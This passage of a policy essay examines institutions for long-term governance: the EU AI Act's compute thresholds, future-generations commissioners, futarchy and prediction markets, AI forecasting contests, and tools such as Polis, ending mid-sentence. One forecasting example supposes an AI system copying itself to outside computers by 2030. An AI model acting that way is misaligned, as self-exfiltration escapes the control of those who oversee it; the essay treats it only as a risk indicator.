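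Acting so quickly meant that taxpayers paid for vaccines that failed, but the successful ones saved enough to make this worthwhile. The loss of scrutiny is harder to defend. England's first lockdown regulations took effect on 26 March 2020, and the Commons did not debate them until 4 May. When the Crown Prosecution Service reviewed early cases that spring, it found that all 44 charges under the Coronavirus Act were wrong because police had applied the Act to people it did not cover.

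### Faster law and its price

Delegated rule-making lets a legislature set the aims of a law and leave the details to a minister or agency, who can change them without a new act. Under the AI Act, the Commission can add to the list of high-risk uses, and Parliament or the Council then has three months to object, or six if it asks for an extension. Similarly, members of the Montreal Protocol, a treaty on the ozone layer, can tighten limits on listed chemicals without ratifying a new agreement. However, fewer elected people examine each rule. In the United States, the process has also become slow. Dickinson describes agencies so burdened by procedure that they avoid formal rule-making and rely on guidance and informal enforcement, which are harder for the public to see or challenge. Enow, in *The 30-Day problem*, suggests standing expert bodies that decide technical matters within limits set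 by elected representatives, subject to audit. That would save time, but only if the representatives had enough expertise of their own to notice when the experts were wrong.

An expiry date makes a rushed law easier to accept, because legislators know they will have to revisit it. Most of the temporary powers in Britain's Coronavirus Act lapsed after two years. The US Congress passed the Patriot Act six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and set 16 of its surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005, but in 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. An expiry date forces a vote, but it doesn't ensure that legislators scrutinise what they are renewing. It also creates a risk that a deadlocked legislature will let a useful safety law lapse.

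In a regulatory sandbox, companies test products under official supervision, often with temporary relief from some rules. Regulators can learn about a technology before they write permanent rules for it, which eases the first half of Collingridge's dilemma. The AI Act requires every member state to have at least one sandbox, though the 2026 amendment delayed the deadline by a year, to August 2027. But sandboxes give the chosen companies privileged access to the people writing the rules, and a small trial reveals little about harms that appear only when millions of people use a product.

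An automatic threshold removes most of the delay from agreeing and enacting rules, because nobody has to pass a new law when a more powerful model appears. The AI Act, for example, presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a "systemic risk". The developer of such a model must notify the Commission within two weeks and take on extra duties, such as testing the model and reporting serious incidents.

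Thresholds go out of date. The Centre for Future Generations cites estimates that AI algorithms become about three times more efficient each year. At that rate, a developer could match a 10^25-operation model two years later with a ninth of the computing, well below the threshold. By the same estimates, the computing used in training grows four- or fivefold a year, so the threshold would also catch more and more models that are no longer remarkable. Someone has to keep updating the threshold, which means delegating power again. Legislators also have to debate the trigger early, when they know least about the technology.

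### The case for slow law

Dickinson argues that new technology rarely needs new law. Fraud is illegal whether or not the fraudster uses a chatbot, and people can sue over a harmful product without a statute that names it. Courts can extend these general principles case by case as evidence comes in. Legislators who write special rules early have to guess how a technology will develop, and the largest companies, which can afford the most lobbyists, influence those guesses. The rules are then hard to update.

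The AI Act's history gives this argument some support. If the EU had passed the original proposal within a year, the law would have had no chapter on general-purpose models, and the EU might then have spent years amending it. The Patriot Act is a more serious example of haste. American officials used one of its provisions to secretly collect the phone records of millions of people, and in 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that Congress had never authorised this. Slower debate might not have prevented the collection, but it would have given opponents more chance to ask what the provision allowed.

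Relying on courts works much less well when harm is vast or permanent, because a lawsuit normally begins after someone has been hurt, and damages are then of little use. A legislature that waits ten years may also face stronger industry lobbying than one that acts now, because interests build up around a technology as it spreads, as *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes.

The case for regulating a technology early is much stronger if the legislature can repeal rules that prove unnecessary. Suppose a safety rule costs $10 billion a year, and regulators need three years to find out whether a danger is real. During those years there is a 5% chance of $1 trillion in permanent damage, which the rule would eliminate. Acting now costs $30 billion, while waiting costs $50 billion on average, so the rule is worth having even though it will probably turn out to be unnecessary. Waiting would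 be cheaper if the chance of disaster were below 3%, or if the legislature could not repeal an unnecessary rule and had to keep it for twenty years, at a cost of $200 billion.

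## Giving future people a voice inside democracies

Several democracies have tried to offset their bias towards the present by creating bodies to speak for people who are not yet born. These bodies leave elections unchanged, but advise, delay or challenge elected politicians. Four have existed long enough to be assessed.

| Body | Who chooses it | Strongest power | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
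| Israel's Commission for Future Generations | A parliamentary committee and the Speaker | Delaying a bill | Closed in 2006 after one term |
| Hungary's ombudsman for future generations | Parliament, by a two-thirds vote | Investigating complaints and going to court | Lost its separate office in 2012 |
| Finland's Committee for the Future | Parliament, from its own members | Advising | Still sitting after more than 30 years |
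| Wales's Future Generations Commissioner | Government ministers | Reviewing a public body, which must reply | Still in office |

### Power and survival

Israel's parliament, the Knesset, set up its commission in 2001 under a former judge, Shlomo Shoham. The commission could propose bills, according to the World Future Council (2016), a foundation that promotes such bodies. But FDSD's *Knesset Commission for Future Generations* (2017) describes the right to enough time to examine a bill as perhaps its most significant power. A government trying to pass a budget by a deadline has to bargain with anyone who can delay it. NCSDs' *National Commission for Future Generations* reports the World Future Council's view that this power amounted to an informal veto. The Knesset closed the commission in 2006.

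Hungary's first ombudsman for future generations, the environmental lawyer Sándor Fülöp, took office in 2008. He could investigate complaints, demand documents and intervene in court cases about the environment. In January 2012 a new law made him a deputy to a general human rights commissioner, with a staff of four, according to Converge. AJBH's *The Role of the Ombudsman*, the office's own account, attributes his resignation that year to the merger. His successors can still comment on draft laws. Parliament seems comfortable with the reduced post, since members elected one of those successors, Gyula Bándi, by 178 votes to 5, according to Daily News Hungary's *Environmental lawyer Bandi elected as green ombudsman*. The post may recover some of its independence, since the party that won the 2026 election had promised to rebuild independent protections for nature, according to Euronews (2026).

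Finland's parliamentary Committee for the Future dates from 1993 and became permanent in 2000. Its 17 members are MPs from all the larger parties. Once each parliamentary term, the government sends parliament a report on the country's long-term future, and the committee responds to it. The committee rarely handles bills and can't delay them.

These cases suggest that parliaments abolish bodies representing future people if they have real power and ignore them otherwise. The philosophers John and MacAskill draw a similar lesson from Israel and Hungary in *Longtermist Institutional Reform*. They think the bodies there were too partisan to survive an election cycle.

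Four cases are too few to establish the rule, and Hungary is weaker evidence for it than it seems. The commissioners for privacy and for minorities lost their separate offices at the same time, so the cause is more likely to have been the government's wider effort to centralise power than any grievance against Fülöp. Powerful unelected bodies can also last. Constitutional courts and central banks regularly frustrate governments, and Wales has a Welsh Language Commissioner who sets and enforces legal standards.

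Whether an office for future generations survives may depend more on who would object to abolishing it. Welsh speakers can vote against a government that abolishes their language commissioner, and investors can punish one that attacks its central bank. People born in 2150 can do neither, so a commissioner for the future needs living allies or strong legal protection. Israel's commission had little of either, and Hungary's government had the two-thirds majority it needed to rewrite the constitution.

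### Wales after ten years

The Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015 requires public bodies to work towards seven goals, such as a healthier and more equal Wales, and to balance short-term needs against long-term ones. The Future Generations Commissioner's main job is to promote this way of working. The commissioner's strongest tool is an investigation called a "section 20 review". The public body under review must take part and respond to the recommendations, but it doesn't have to follow them.

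Official reviewers have been disappointed by the Act's results. In 2025 the Auditor General for Wales concluded that it was influencing planning and daily decisions but not driving the system-wide change it was meant to bring. *Fit for the Future?* (2026), a review by the Welsh parliament's Equality and Social Justice Committee, also found mixed progress. Witnesses repeatedly complained of a "lack of teeth", and nobody had successfully used the Act to challenge a public body's decision. One economist told the committee that the commissioner had £1.6 million a year to guide a public sector that spends almost £30 billion.

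Commissioners had completed only two section 20 reviews by March 2026, both before the current commissioner, Derek Walker, took office. Reviews are expensive, and a change in accounting rules had stopped Walker from saving up for one. Future Generations Wales' *Section 20 Review* (2026) lists a new review, Project Ynni. The number of reviews somewhat understates the power's effect, because Walker's predecessor, Sophie Howe, told the committee that threatening a review had sometimes been enough to get action.

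The Welsh government's long argument over a motorway shows how hard it is to measure the commissioner's influence. Howe opposed a plan for a relief road around Newport, and the first minister, Mark Drakeford, cancelled it in 2019. But he cited cost as well as the environment, so he might have cancelled it anyway. In October 2026, before a new announcement about the road, Walker urged ministers not to "take Wales backwards", according to Price (2026), in *Future Generations Commissioner issues warning to Welsh Government over M4 plans*. The government ruled out the old route but began an 18-month study of "roads-based" options that could include a new motorway, according to Ames (2026), in *In search of the least best solution*. Black (2026), in *A U-turn too far*, notes with some scorn that Labour, which had passed the Act and cancelled the road, now wanted to build an amended version.

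Walker's latest request, made in November 2026, is for a pause in approving new AI data centres until Wales has national guidance and safeguards (Price, 2026, *Future Generations Commissioner calls for pause on all AI data centres*). A countryside charity has since backed him (Shipton, 2026, *Countryside charity joins call for moratorium on new data centres in Wales*). Ministers are free to refuse. Even if they agreed, developers could build in England instead, which is again the problem of the unbound outsider.

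The Senedd committee wants the government to consider having parliament, instead of ministers, appoint and fund the commissioner, which would give the office some protection from the people it criticises. It also wants the government to consider letting the commissioner take public bodies to court. This would make Wales a much better test of whether a body representing future people can gain power and survive. Two researchers, citing Israel, warned the committee that such a body might not survive if it gained power.

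### From advice to a second chamber

John and MacAskill would start with bodies too weak to provoke a backlash and build stronger ones over decades. They first propose research institutes inside government that are free to choose their own topics. The American model is the Office of Technology Assessment, which produced about 750 studies for Congress between 1972 and 1995. In one survey, 91% of congressional staff rated its reports useful or very useful, and one analysis credited its work on synthetic fuels with helping to save about $60 billion. Congress still abolished the office, and the obvious objection to the proposal is that information doesn't change what wins votes or protect the people who supply it.

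John and MacAskill also propose "futures assemblies", permanent citizens' assemblies of 50 to 250 people chosen by lot, who would serve for about two years and advise the government on behalf of future generations. Members wouldn't need to win elections or raise money. The two expect that ignoring an assembly would damage a government's reputation. Ministers in Wales have suffered little visible damage from disregarding the commissioner, though an assembly might attract more public support than one official.

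A "posterity impact statement" would set out a bill's long-term effects and how its sponsors would reduce any harm. In the soft version, a bad forecast would only embarrass the sponsors, while in the hard version they would pay an insurance premium to cover the expected damage. The main risk is adding paperwork, since Welsh public bodies already write plans and reports that, according to the local government association, people often ignore. A forecast of a bill's effects in 2126 may also be little better than a guess, and long assessments can delay laws that would help future people.

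The boldest proposal is an upper house devoted to future generations that would have to approve every law. Its members would be chosen by lottery, with some seats reserved for experts. Their pensions would depend on how well their decisions turned out decades later, either measured against targets set in advance or judged by the upper house of that time.

The democratic objection is serious, because people whom nobody elected could block any law and voters could not remove them. The pension scheme also gives a member who serves at 40 and collects at 70 no direct reward for preventing a disaster 100 years away. John and MacAskill answer this with a chain in which each house judges the previous one, knowing that a later house will judge it in turn. But a chain can reward the wrong thing just as reliably, since each house has a reason to build monuments if every house expects its successor to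 reward spending on them. John and MacAskill call the idea speculative and say it would need a more future-minded culture than any modern nation has.

### Weighting votes by age

Other reformers would give some voters more influence in elections. Under Demeny voting, parents cast extra votes on behalf of their children. MacAskill has suggested giving younger adults' votes more weight because they will live with the results for longer.

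Suppose each vote is weighted by how many more years the voter can expect to live. In a town with 300 voters aged 20, who can expect 60 more years, and 600 voters aged 60, who can expect 20, the older group's share of the vote would fall from about 67% to 40%.

This breaks the principle of one person, one vote. Supporters reply that the weights even out over a lifetime, because everyone is young before they are old. But people who are already old when the rule begins would lose influence without ever having had the bonus.

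A more practical objection is that younger voters may not vote for the distant future. Even a 20-year-old is unlikely to see 2100. Barnfield's experiment also suggested that people don't value the future mainly according to how much of it they will see, and if so, shifting votes towards the young may not change much. Under Demeny voting, a parent who wants lower taxes today could use the extra votes to support them.

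### Speaking for the future in Japan

Japanese researchers have tested whether people behave differently when one of them is assigned to represent people not yet born. *Future Design* (Saijo, 2019) describes the movement behind this work and its main method, the "imaginary future generation". The RSA's *Can people be encouraged to take the needs of their distant descendants* (2021) includes Saijo's explanation of the first laboratory experiment.

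*Negotiating with the Future* reports an experiment in which groups of three chose between option A, worth $36, and option B, worth $27. If a group took A, both options were worth $9 less for the next group, so after four groups in a row took A, it would be worth nothing to the fifth. A group that cared only about its own money would always take A. In one version of the experiment, only 7 of 25 groups (28%) chose B, the sustainable option. In the other, the researchers picked one member of each group at random to negotiate on behalf of future generations, and 60% of groups chose B.

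If every group followed these averages whatever it inherited, option A would be worth about $10 on average to the fifth group after four groups without a representative, and about $22 after four groups with one. Even the higher figure is well short of the original $36.

The representatives may not have persuaded anyone. If about 35% of individuals favour B and groups of three decide by majority, B wins in 28% of groups. If one member is replaced by somebody certain to back B, only one of the other two needs to agree, which happens about 58% of the time. That is almost exactly the observed result, and it doesn't require anyone to change their mind. The groups negotiated and did not have to follow a majority, so this is only a possible explanation. If it's right, taking part in the decision matters more than arguing well, and purely advisory commissioners would have less influence than those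 who help decide.

Yahaba, a small town in northern Japan, brought the method into local government in 2015. Some residents planned the town's future as themselves, while others planned as if they were living there in 2060. After residents discussed the future of the water system, the town raised its water charges by 6% in 2017 to help pay for replacing ageing pipes. Its mayor later declared it a "Future Design Town". The increase is encouraging because people rarely welcome higher bills, but there was no matched town without the exercise for comparison, and many of the residents who paid will themselves use the new pipes. Researchers have since applied the method to national policy. In *Consumers' values and preferences for long-term policies in multifaceted rice production*, Nakagawa, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) had people consider rice policy from the perspective of 2050.

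### Who checks the proxy?

In the laboratory everyone knew the next group would want more money, but real proxies can't be so sure what future people will want. One could oppose nuclear power because of the waste while another supports it because of the climate, and both could sincerely claim to speak for people living in 2150. Walker wants to pause data centres, but someone else might argue that people not yet born will benefit from the medicines AI helps to discover. Voters can tell an ordinary representative that he has misunderstood them and then vote him out, but nobody can do this for people who don't exist yet, so a proxy can easily present his own politics as theirs.

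The philosopher Derek Parfit pointed out that a major policy changes where people work and whom they meet, and so which children are born. People living in 2150 under a bad energy policy could not say that a better policy would have improved their lives, because they would probably never have existed under it. We can still say that one future would contain worse lives than another, but a proxy who argues this way is defending a view about what makes a future good rather than the wishes of particular people.

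Defenders reply that the law already lets people speak for those who can't speak for themselves. A court can appoint a guardian for a baby or an unconscious patient. The guardian doesn't need to guess every preference, only to protect basic interests, avoid conflicts of interest and give reasons that a judge can examine. Courts have handled claims about the future in a similar way. *The Role and Activity of the Deputy Commissioner for Fundamental Rights* (Krajnyák, 2023) lists several prominent cases, including *Minors Oposa*, in which the Supreme Court of the Philippines allowed children to sue over logging on behalf of future generations. In *Neubauer*, in 2021, Germany's constitutional court ruled that the country's climate law left too much of the burden until after 2030, and parliament tightened the law's targets within months.

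The comparison helps most where the interest is obvious. A proxy can be fairly sure that people in 2150 will want clean groundwater and a habitable climate, but not that they will mind a motorway around Newport. One limit is that the German judges relied on the freedoms of young people already alive, not on rights held by the unborn. Another is that a child can grow up and sue a bad guardian, whereas a commissioner's worst mistakes may appear only after everyone responsible is dead. People living now therefore have to provide any check on a proxy, which is a reason to let the proxy delay decisions and demand public reasons for them, but not make them.

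## Governing by forecasts and prediction markets

A forecast of next year's unemployment can be checked once the year is over, unlike a commissioner's claims about what people in 2150 will want. Some reformers would therefore give more influence to forecasters with good records, or to markets in which people bet on the results of policies. If this worked, governments would notice dangers earlier and find it harder to present wishful thinking as a plan.

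In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if a stated event happens. If a contract that pays $1 in the event of a certain dam failing by 2030 sells for 4 cents, traders collectively put the chance of failure at roughly 4%. Anyone who has better information can profit by trading, which moves the price towards a more accurate estimate. Such markets have a good record for accuracy, according to research cited in *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (2025).

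### Voting on goals, betting on policies

Futarchy, the most ambitious version of this idea, leaves goals to voters and policies to markets. In *Shall we vote on values, but bet on beliefs?*, its inventor, the economist Robin Hanson (2013), argues that democracies often fail to pool what people know, while speculative markets are very good at it. Elected representatives would oversee the measurement of national welfare, which might combine income, health and the state of the environment.

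Suppose someone proposes a carbon tax. An exchange opens two markets in contracts that pay $1 for each point of national welfare ten years later. Trades in the first market count only if the tax becomes law, and trades in the second only if it doesn't. If the contracts sell for $63 in the first and $60 in the second, traders expect the country to be three points better off with the tax, so it becomes law. The exchange then cancels every trade in the second market and refunds the money, because nobody will know how the country would have done without the tax. If welfare turns out to be 70, a trader who paid $63 in the first market receives $70.

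This division of labour assumes that voters can write down what they care about. If the measure leaves out a harm, that harm has no effect on the price, even if many traders expect it. *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* also warns that a handful of people might settle the details, even if a routine vote approves them. Voters could correct a bad measure at the next election, but no minister would be responsible for a bad law, and voters could not remove the traders.

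### A good policy that looks harmful

The main objection to futarchy is that a conditional price shows what traders expect if a government adopts a policy, which can differ greatly from what they expect the policy to cause. Suppose a country's welfare is 80 in good times and 40 in bad times, which are equally likely. A relief programme would add 5 points in either case. The finance minister knows from confidential figures which times are coming, and adopts the programme in 90% of bad times and 10% of good ones. Traders know these rates but not the confidential figures.

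| Market | Chance of bad times | Welfare in bad times | Welfare in good times | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programme adopted | 90% | 45 | 85 | $49 |
| Programme rejected | 10% | 40 | 80 | $76 |

The programme appears to cause a 27-point drop, although it would add 5 points. The traders are right to price it this way, because adoption really is a sign of bad times and anyone who ignored that would lose money. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* raised the problem in 2015. In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, the pseudonymous blogger dynomight compares it to the finding that people with high vitamin D levels are only about 56% as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels. People with high levels are also richer and thinner, and trials suggest that the vitamin itself does little.

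Hanson has discussed this bias since 1999 and thinks it can be avoided. In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, he says it arises only when the decision is based on information that appears after traders have set a price. One fix is to let people who know what the decision-maker knows trade in the market, and to announce the timing of the decision shortly beforehand. In the example, prices would then be $45 and $40 in bad times, or $85 and $80 in good ones, and the difference would reflect the programme's true benefit of 5 points either way. But this would let officials profit from state secrets. An official with influence over the decision could also place a bet and then steer the government towards the choice that paid off.

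Another repair is to make some decisions at random. If a coin toss decides whether to adopt the programme, traders can infer nothing about the times from its adoption, and the prices are $65 and $60. A government could use the coin for only 5% of its decisions and refund all bets on the rest, but the stakes would then have to be about 20 times larger to justify the same research by traders. The government would also choose the policy that looked worse 2.5% of the time. That might be tolerable for a change in parking charges, but no sensible government would toss a coin over whether to permit research that could start a pandemic.

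The flaw can remain even when the decision depends only on prices and no minister has private information. dynomight shows this with two coins. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of being a trick coin that always lands heads, and otherwise it always lands tails. The exchange flips the coin whose contract trades higher, pays $1 for heads and cancels the other market. Coin A is slightly more likely to land heads, but coin B's contract is worth more because other traders might find out which kind of coin it is. If they learn that it always lands heads, its price will rise and the contract will pay, and if they learn that it always lands tails, its price will collapse and buyers will get a refund. When Bolton Bailey ran one version as a real market, traders bid coin B far above coin A.

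In Bailey's version the truth came out a day before trading closed, so the early prices did no harm. They could do harm if the market closed first. If it is equally likely to close before or after the truth comes out, coin B should sell for about 74 cents. Even if coin B's chance of landing heads were only 45%, it would still sell for about 62 cents, enough to beat coin A. A commenter on dynomight's post objects that traders would sell an overpriced option once it looked likely to win, but 62 cents is a fair price for a contract that comes with a refund in the worst case.

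Hanson's answer is to hold a new market just before each possible decision date, with "wait" as a third option alongside the two coins. This works well enough for the coins, but it is less helpful to a government in an emergency, when information arrives every day and waiting may be the most dangerous choice. dynomight also proves that no change to the payouts can solve the problem as long as a low price cancels the bets. dynomight still wants more conditional markets, provided that people read their prices as sceptically as any other statistical correlation. That seems right, and it supports using the markets to advise governments but not to decide for them.

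### Trials on the blockchain

No national government has adopted futarchy. The best-known trials are in blockchain-run DAOs. MetaDAO, launched in November 2023, opens a "pass" market and a "fail" market for each proposal. Blockworks' *Futarchy needs 'one great success' to become Solana's go-to governance model* explains that traders bet on how each result would affect the price of the organisation's token. The token price replaces national welfare as the measure of success, which avoids most arguments about values because nearly every holder wants the price to rise.

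The most famous attempt at manipulation failed. According to Solana Compass' *The Rise of MetaDAO*, a trader named Ben Hawkins proposed to buy $50,000 of MetaDAO's tokens below the market price and spent $250,000 trying to make the proposal look valuable, but other traders bet against him. In theory, manipulation should fail this way, because anyone who pushes a price too high offers easy profits to those who sell. But the story comes from MetaDAO's founder, who has an interest in it. MetaDAO also refunds trades in the losing market, so Hawkins should have recovered whatever he spent on the pass side. A failed attempt may therefore cost too little to discourage the next one.

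In October 2025, traders rejected a plan to sell $6 million of new tokens to two investment firms at a discount of roughly 30%. The Defiant's *MetaDAO Community Votes Against VC Discount in $6M OTC Deal* puts the trading volume at just over $878,800 in digital dollars. The decision looks sensible, but it was also easy, because the firms would have received tokens worth about $2.6 million more than they paid. A company trying to defeat a safety rule that would cost it $1 billion could spend far more than that market's entire trading volume. Other traders could in principle profit by betting against the company, but they would need large funds and confidence about what the rule would do.

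*Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* describes ways a proposer can raise the "pass" price without creating matching value. For instance, a proposer could push up the price by promising to buy a large number of tokens if the plan goes through, however bad the plan was. The essay concludes that people have to screen the proposals, so a futarchy of this kind can't be both open to everyone and fully automatic. The people who screen proposals therefore have much of the power that the markets were supposed to replace.

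MetaDAO has grown unevenly. Six projects launched tokens through it in the last quarter of 2025, compared with one in each earlier quarter, according to Pine Analytics' *MetaDAO Q4 2025 Quarterly Report*. Blockworks Research's *Futarchy everywhere* reports that MetaDAO itself has raised more than $13 million in rounds that its markets approved. But its revenue fell by almost 80% in the first quarter of 2026, to $556,000, and in July it held only about $1.25 million. An imitator called Umia plans to legally bind its managers to the results of decision markets, but as of July it had not announced a completed fundraising. MetaDAO's founder told Blockworks that getting people to learn how futarchy works had been harder than expected. It would presumably be harder still with members of the public, who would have less money at stake in each decision.

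### Bets that take fifty years

A token price responds within days, but long-run risks are the hardest case for any betting market. At 5% interest, a dollar due in 50 years is worth about 9 cents today. Suppose a contract costs 5 cents and pays a dollar in 50 years if a nuclear waste store has leaked by then, and a geologist knows that the true chance is 10%. On average she would double her money by buying it, but over 50 years that is a return of only 1.4% a year. She would earn more by leaving her money in the bank, so she doesn't buy and the price stays too low.

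The exchange could invest the traders' stakes and pay out the interest as well. The geologist would then earn, on average, about 1.4% a year more than the bank pays. But she would probably lose her whole stake and might not live to collect any winnings, so few people in her position would do months of research to make the bet.

Bets on human extinction don't work, because nobody would be left to pay or collect if it happened. Anyone who bets against extinction wins in every future where money still matters, so the price of an extinction contract should fall towards zero however great the danger is.

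The same problem would bias futarchy against preventing extinction. Suppose welfare will be 80 if humanity survives and 0 if it doesn't, and the chance of extinction is 10%. A safety rule would cut that chance to 1% but lower welfare to 79 if humanity survives. The rule would raise expected welfare from 72 to about 78. But traders care only about futures in which they can spend their winnings, so they would pay $79 with the rule and $80 without it. Futarchy would therefore reject the rule.

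Traders could instead bet on what experts will say later. *Potentially great ways forecasting can improve the longterm* suggests having forecasters predict how evaluators will judge a project some years after it is funded. For the safety rule, contracts could pay according to a panel's estimate in five years' time of how much the rule had reduced the risk. A dollar in five years is worth about 78 cents today, and traders would probably live long enough to collect their winnings. However, they would be predicting the panel's opinion, including its prejudices. If everyone expected the panel to dismiss a danger, a trader who knew better would lose money by betting on the truth. John and MacAskill's chain of upper houses, each judging the one before, has much the same weakness.

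Another approach is to look for early signs. From May 2022 to October 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute interviewed 24 people to develop "conditional trees", a way of finding near-term questions whose answers would most change a long-term forecast. Suppose forecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 10%, and the chance that an AI system will copy itself to outside computers by 2030 at 20%. If they would raise the first estimate to 30% if the copying happened and lower it to 5% if it didn't, the result in 2030 would tell them something important about the long-term risk. But it wouldn't show whether the 30% and 5% were right, because those are judgements that nobody can score until much later.

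### The AI forecasters of 2026

AI has made good short-term forecasts much cheaper, though it can't shorten the wait. The benchmark is "superforecasters", the psychologist Philip Tetlock's name for people with exceptional records on questions such as whether two countries will go to war within a year. Hiring a team of them costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the blogger Scott Alexander asked a specialised AI system how likely it was that the rate of colds would halve by 2040. The forecast took five minutes and cost $8.

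In September 2026, AI systems took the first two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines. AFP reported that no AI had won it before. The result was impressive, but a single contest involves a lot of luck. An AI system from the company Preseen finished third in the spring but was about 40th partway through the summer. Despite working with Preseen, de Neufville (2026) describes these tournaments in *Tetlock Among the Machines* as closer to exhibition matches than strict head-to-head tests.

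Metaculus also runs a stricter comparison between ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson 2026) reports that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question in summer 2026. If the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 93% of the time. A year earlier the professionals had led by 20 points. Individually, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot. A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by about 12 points, so a government that averaged whatever AI forecasts it could find would do much worse than one that chose carefully.

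ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, gives similar results. A forecaster who answers 50% to every question scores 50, and one who is certain and right every time scores 100. Harford (2026) reports in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that superforecasters score 68.9, the best specialised AI 68.8 and ordinary people 62.8. However, the superforecasters answered their questions in 2024, and the AI systems are answering different ones. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* acknowledges that the adjustment for this difference becomes less reliable with time.

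It is also unclear how much of this skill is the forecasters' own. Some of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction markets, and entrants see the market's current price. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) reports that none of the 527 entrants had reliably beaten that price by August 2026. On those questions, a government might do about as well by looking up the market price. AI has a clearer advantage on the many questions that have no market.

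AI might also get around the causal flaw. A betting market can pay out only on observable events, but a minister can ask an AI system what a policy would cause. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that about a year earlier AI systems had done significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, and experts still thought them behind top superforecasters. Causal answers are hard to check because history happens only once. The Forecasting Research Institute is therefore testing AI systems on *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and play on.

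### From months to decades

Almost all of this evidence comes from questions that resolve within months. Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, gives two reasons to doubt that forecasting skill carries over to long-term questions. Forecasters improve by finding out that they were wrong, which takes decades on a long-term question. They may also learn habits that work only over short periods. For example, assuming that "things will change more slowly than you think" works well over six months but could be badly wrong over thirty years.

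Forecasts of AI progress suggest that this worry is justified. According to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters have underestimated the speed of AI progress every year. In summer 2026 they gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of mathematics' Millennium Prize problems that year, and it solved one in September. Metaculus's forecasters had given a bot a 15% chance of winning the summer cup, and one won. Either miss alone could be chance, but repeated errors in the same direction are harder to explain that way.

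Forecasts of disasters are difficult to score even over short periods, because disasters are rare. Suppose a forecaster gives each of 50 unrelated disasters a 1% chance when the true figure is 2%. About 36% of the time, none of them will happen, and the forecaster will seem too pessimistic despite having been too optimistic. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million forecasts. Overall, events happened about as often as predicted, but the forecasts were systematically too high or too low in some of the most consequential areas.

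Agreement between forecasters is only weak evidence that their forecasts are accurate. On the question about colds, two AI systems gave 7% and 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%. They may all be right, or they may all have made the same mistake because they relied on the same published research. Forecasts for 2040 are still worth having, since the alternative is usually an official's unrecorded guess, but nobody yet knows how reliable they are.

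### Whether governments would listen

Governments have sometimes rejected forecasting tools before finding out whether they worked. In 2003 the US Defense Department planned a market, which Hanson helped to design, for bets on political and military events in the Middle East. Two senators denounced it as gambling on terrorism, and the department cancelled it the next day.

Forecasters are partly to blame for being ignored. A minister who hears that the chance of a pandemic is 11% doesn't learn why, or what would lower it. *The rationale-shaped hole at the heart of forecasting* argues that missing explanations put off academics, journalists and executives as well as the public. AI systems can help because they can show their sources and answer follow-up questions at any hour. But Harford points out that officials who only read the answer miss what they would learn by working through the forecast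 together.

A government that acts on a forecast can also make it look wrong. If a warning leads ministers to strengthen a dam and the dam holds, critics can say the forecasters exaggerated. Publishing two forecasts, one assuming the repairs and one assuming no repairs, would make that criticism harder to sustain. But a minister who expects no credit for preventing a disaster has little reason to ask for either forecast.

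Alexander hopes that a long record of accurate forecasts might gradually lead people to trust AI forecasters, but doubts that they will change policy soon, since governments already do many things that hardly any expert supports. Enthusiasts can also resist forecasts they dislike. Alexander asked two AI systems how likely the United States and China were to sign a treaty slowing AI, enforced by cryptographic checks on data centres. Their estimates were 1% and 2.2%. Alexander, whose own movement had put much of its money and energy into such a treaty, decided that the systems were not good at this kind of question. That may well be true, but a minister could dismiss any unwelcome forecast of the distant future on the same grounds.

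## AI-assisted deliberation and citizens' assemblies

Even if everyone trusted a forecast, people would still have to agree on what to do about it and who should pay. Elections and referendums let everybody take part, but nobody has to consider the other side's reasons. A citizens' assembly gives people chosen by lot time to study a public question, consider each other's reasons and make recommendations, but it usually has only 50 to 200 members, as Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) note in *Position*. The political scientist James Fishkin calls the difficulty of combining equal influence, mass participation and serious discussion a trilemma.

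Several software systems try to ease the trilemma. The best-known ones reward proposals that appeal to people who usually disagree, which could help with a long-run risk if disagreement among voters or parties is the obstacle to action.

### Polis

Polis is an open-source program, begun in 2012, in which people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements. They can add statements but can't reply to anyone else's, which leaves little room for insults. The votes form a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement. Agreement counts as 1, disagreement as −1 and a pass as 0.

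The program uses principal component analysis to find the two directions in which voters differ most, and places everyone on a map with those directions as its axes. People who vote alike land close together. K-means clustering then divides the map into a few groups. It starts with a guess at the centre of each group, assigns everyone to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its members, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. The groups are based only on votes, so the program needs no information about anyone's party or age.

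Polis measures common ground on a statement by multiplying together the share of each group that agrees with it, so a group of 100 people counts as much as a group of 900.

| Statement | Large group agreeing | Small group agreeing | Everyone agreeing | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular with the majority | 90% | 10% | 82% | 0.09 |
| Moderately popular with both | 65% | 65% | 65% | 0.42 |

A simple poll would favour the first statement, but Polis ranks the second well above it. The small group influences the score as much as the large one, which protects minorities but also lets an organised minority keep a statement's score low. Bland statements, such as general support for safety, tend to do well because hardly anyone opposes them. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) add in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that people who only vote on separate statements may never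 engage with each other's reasoning.

### Community Notes

Ranking material by its appeal across a divide, instead of by its total popularity, is called bridging-based ranking. Its largest use is in Community Notes on the social network X, where volunteers write corrections to misleading posts and other volunteers rate them. A "helpful" rating counts as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. The program then fits this model to all the ratings:

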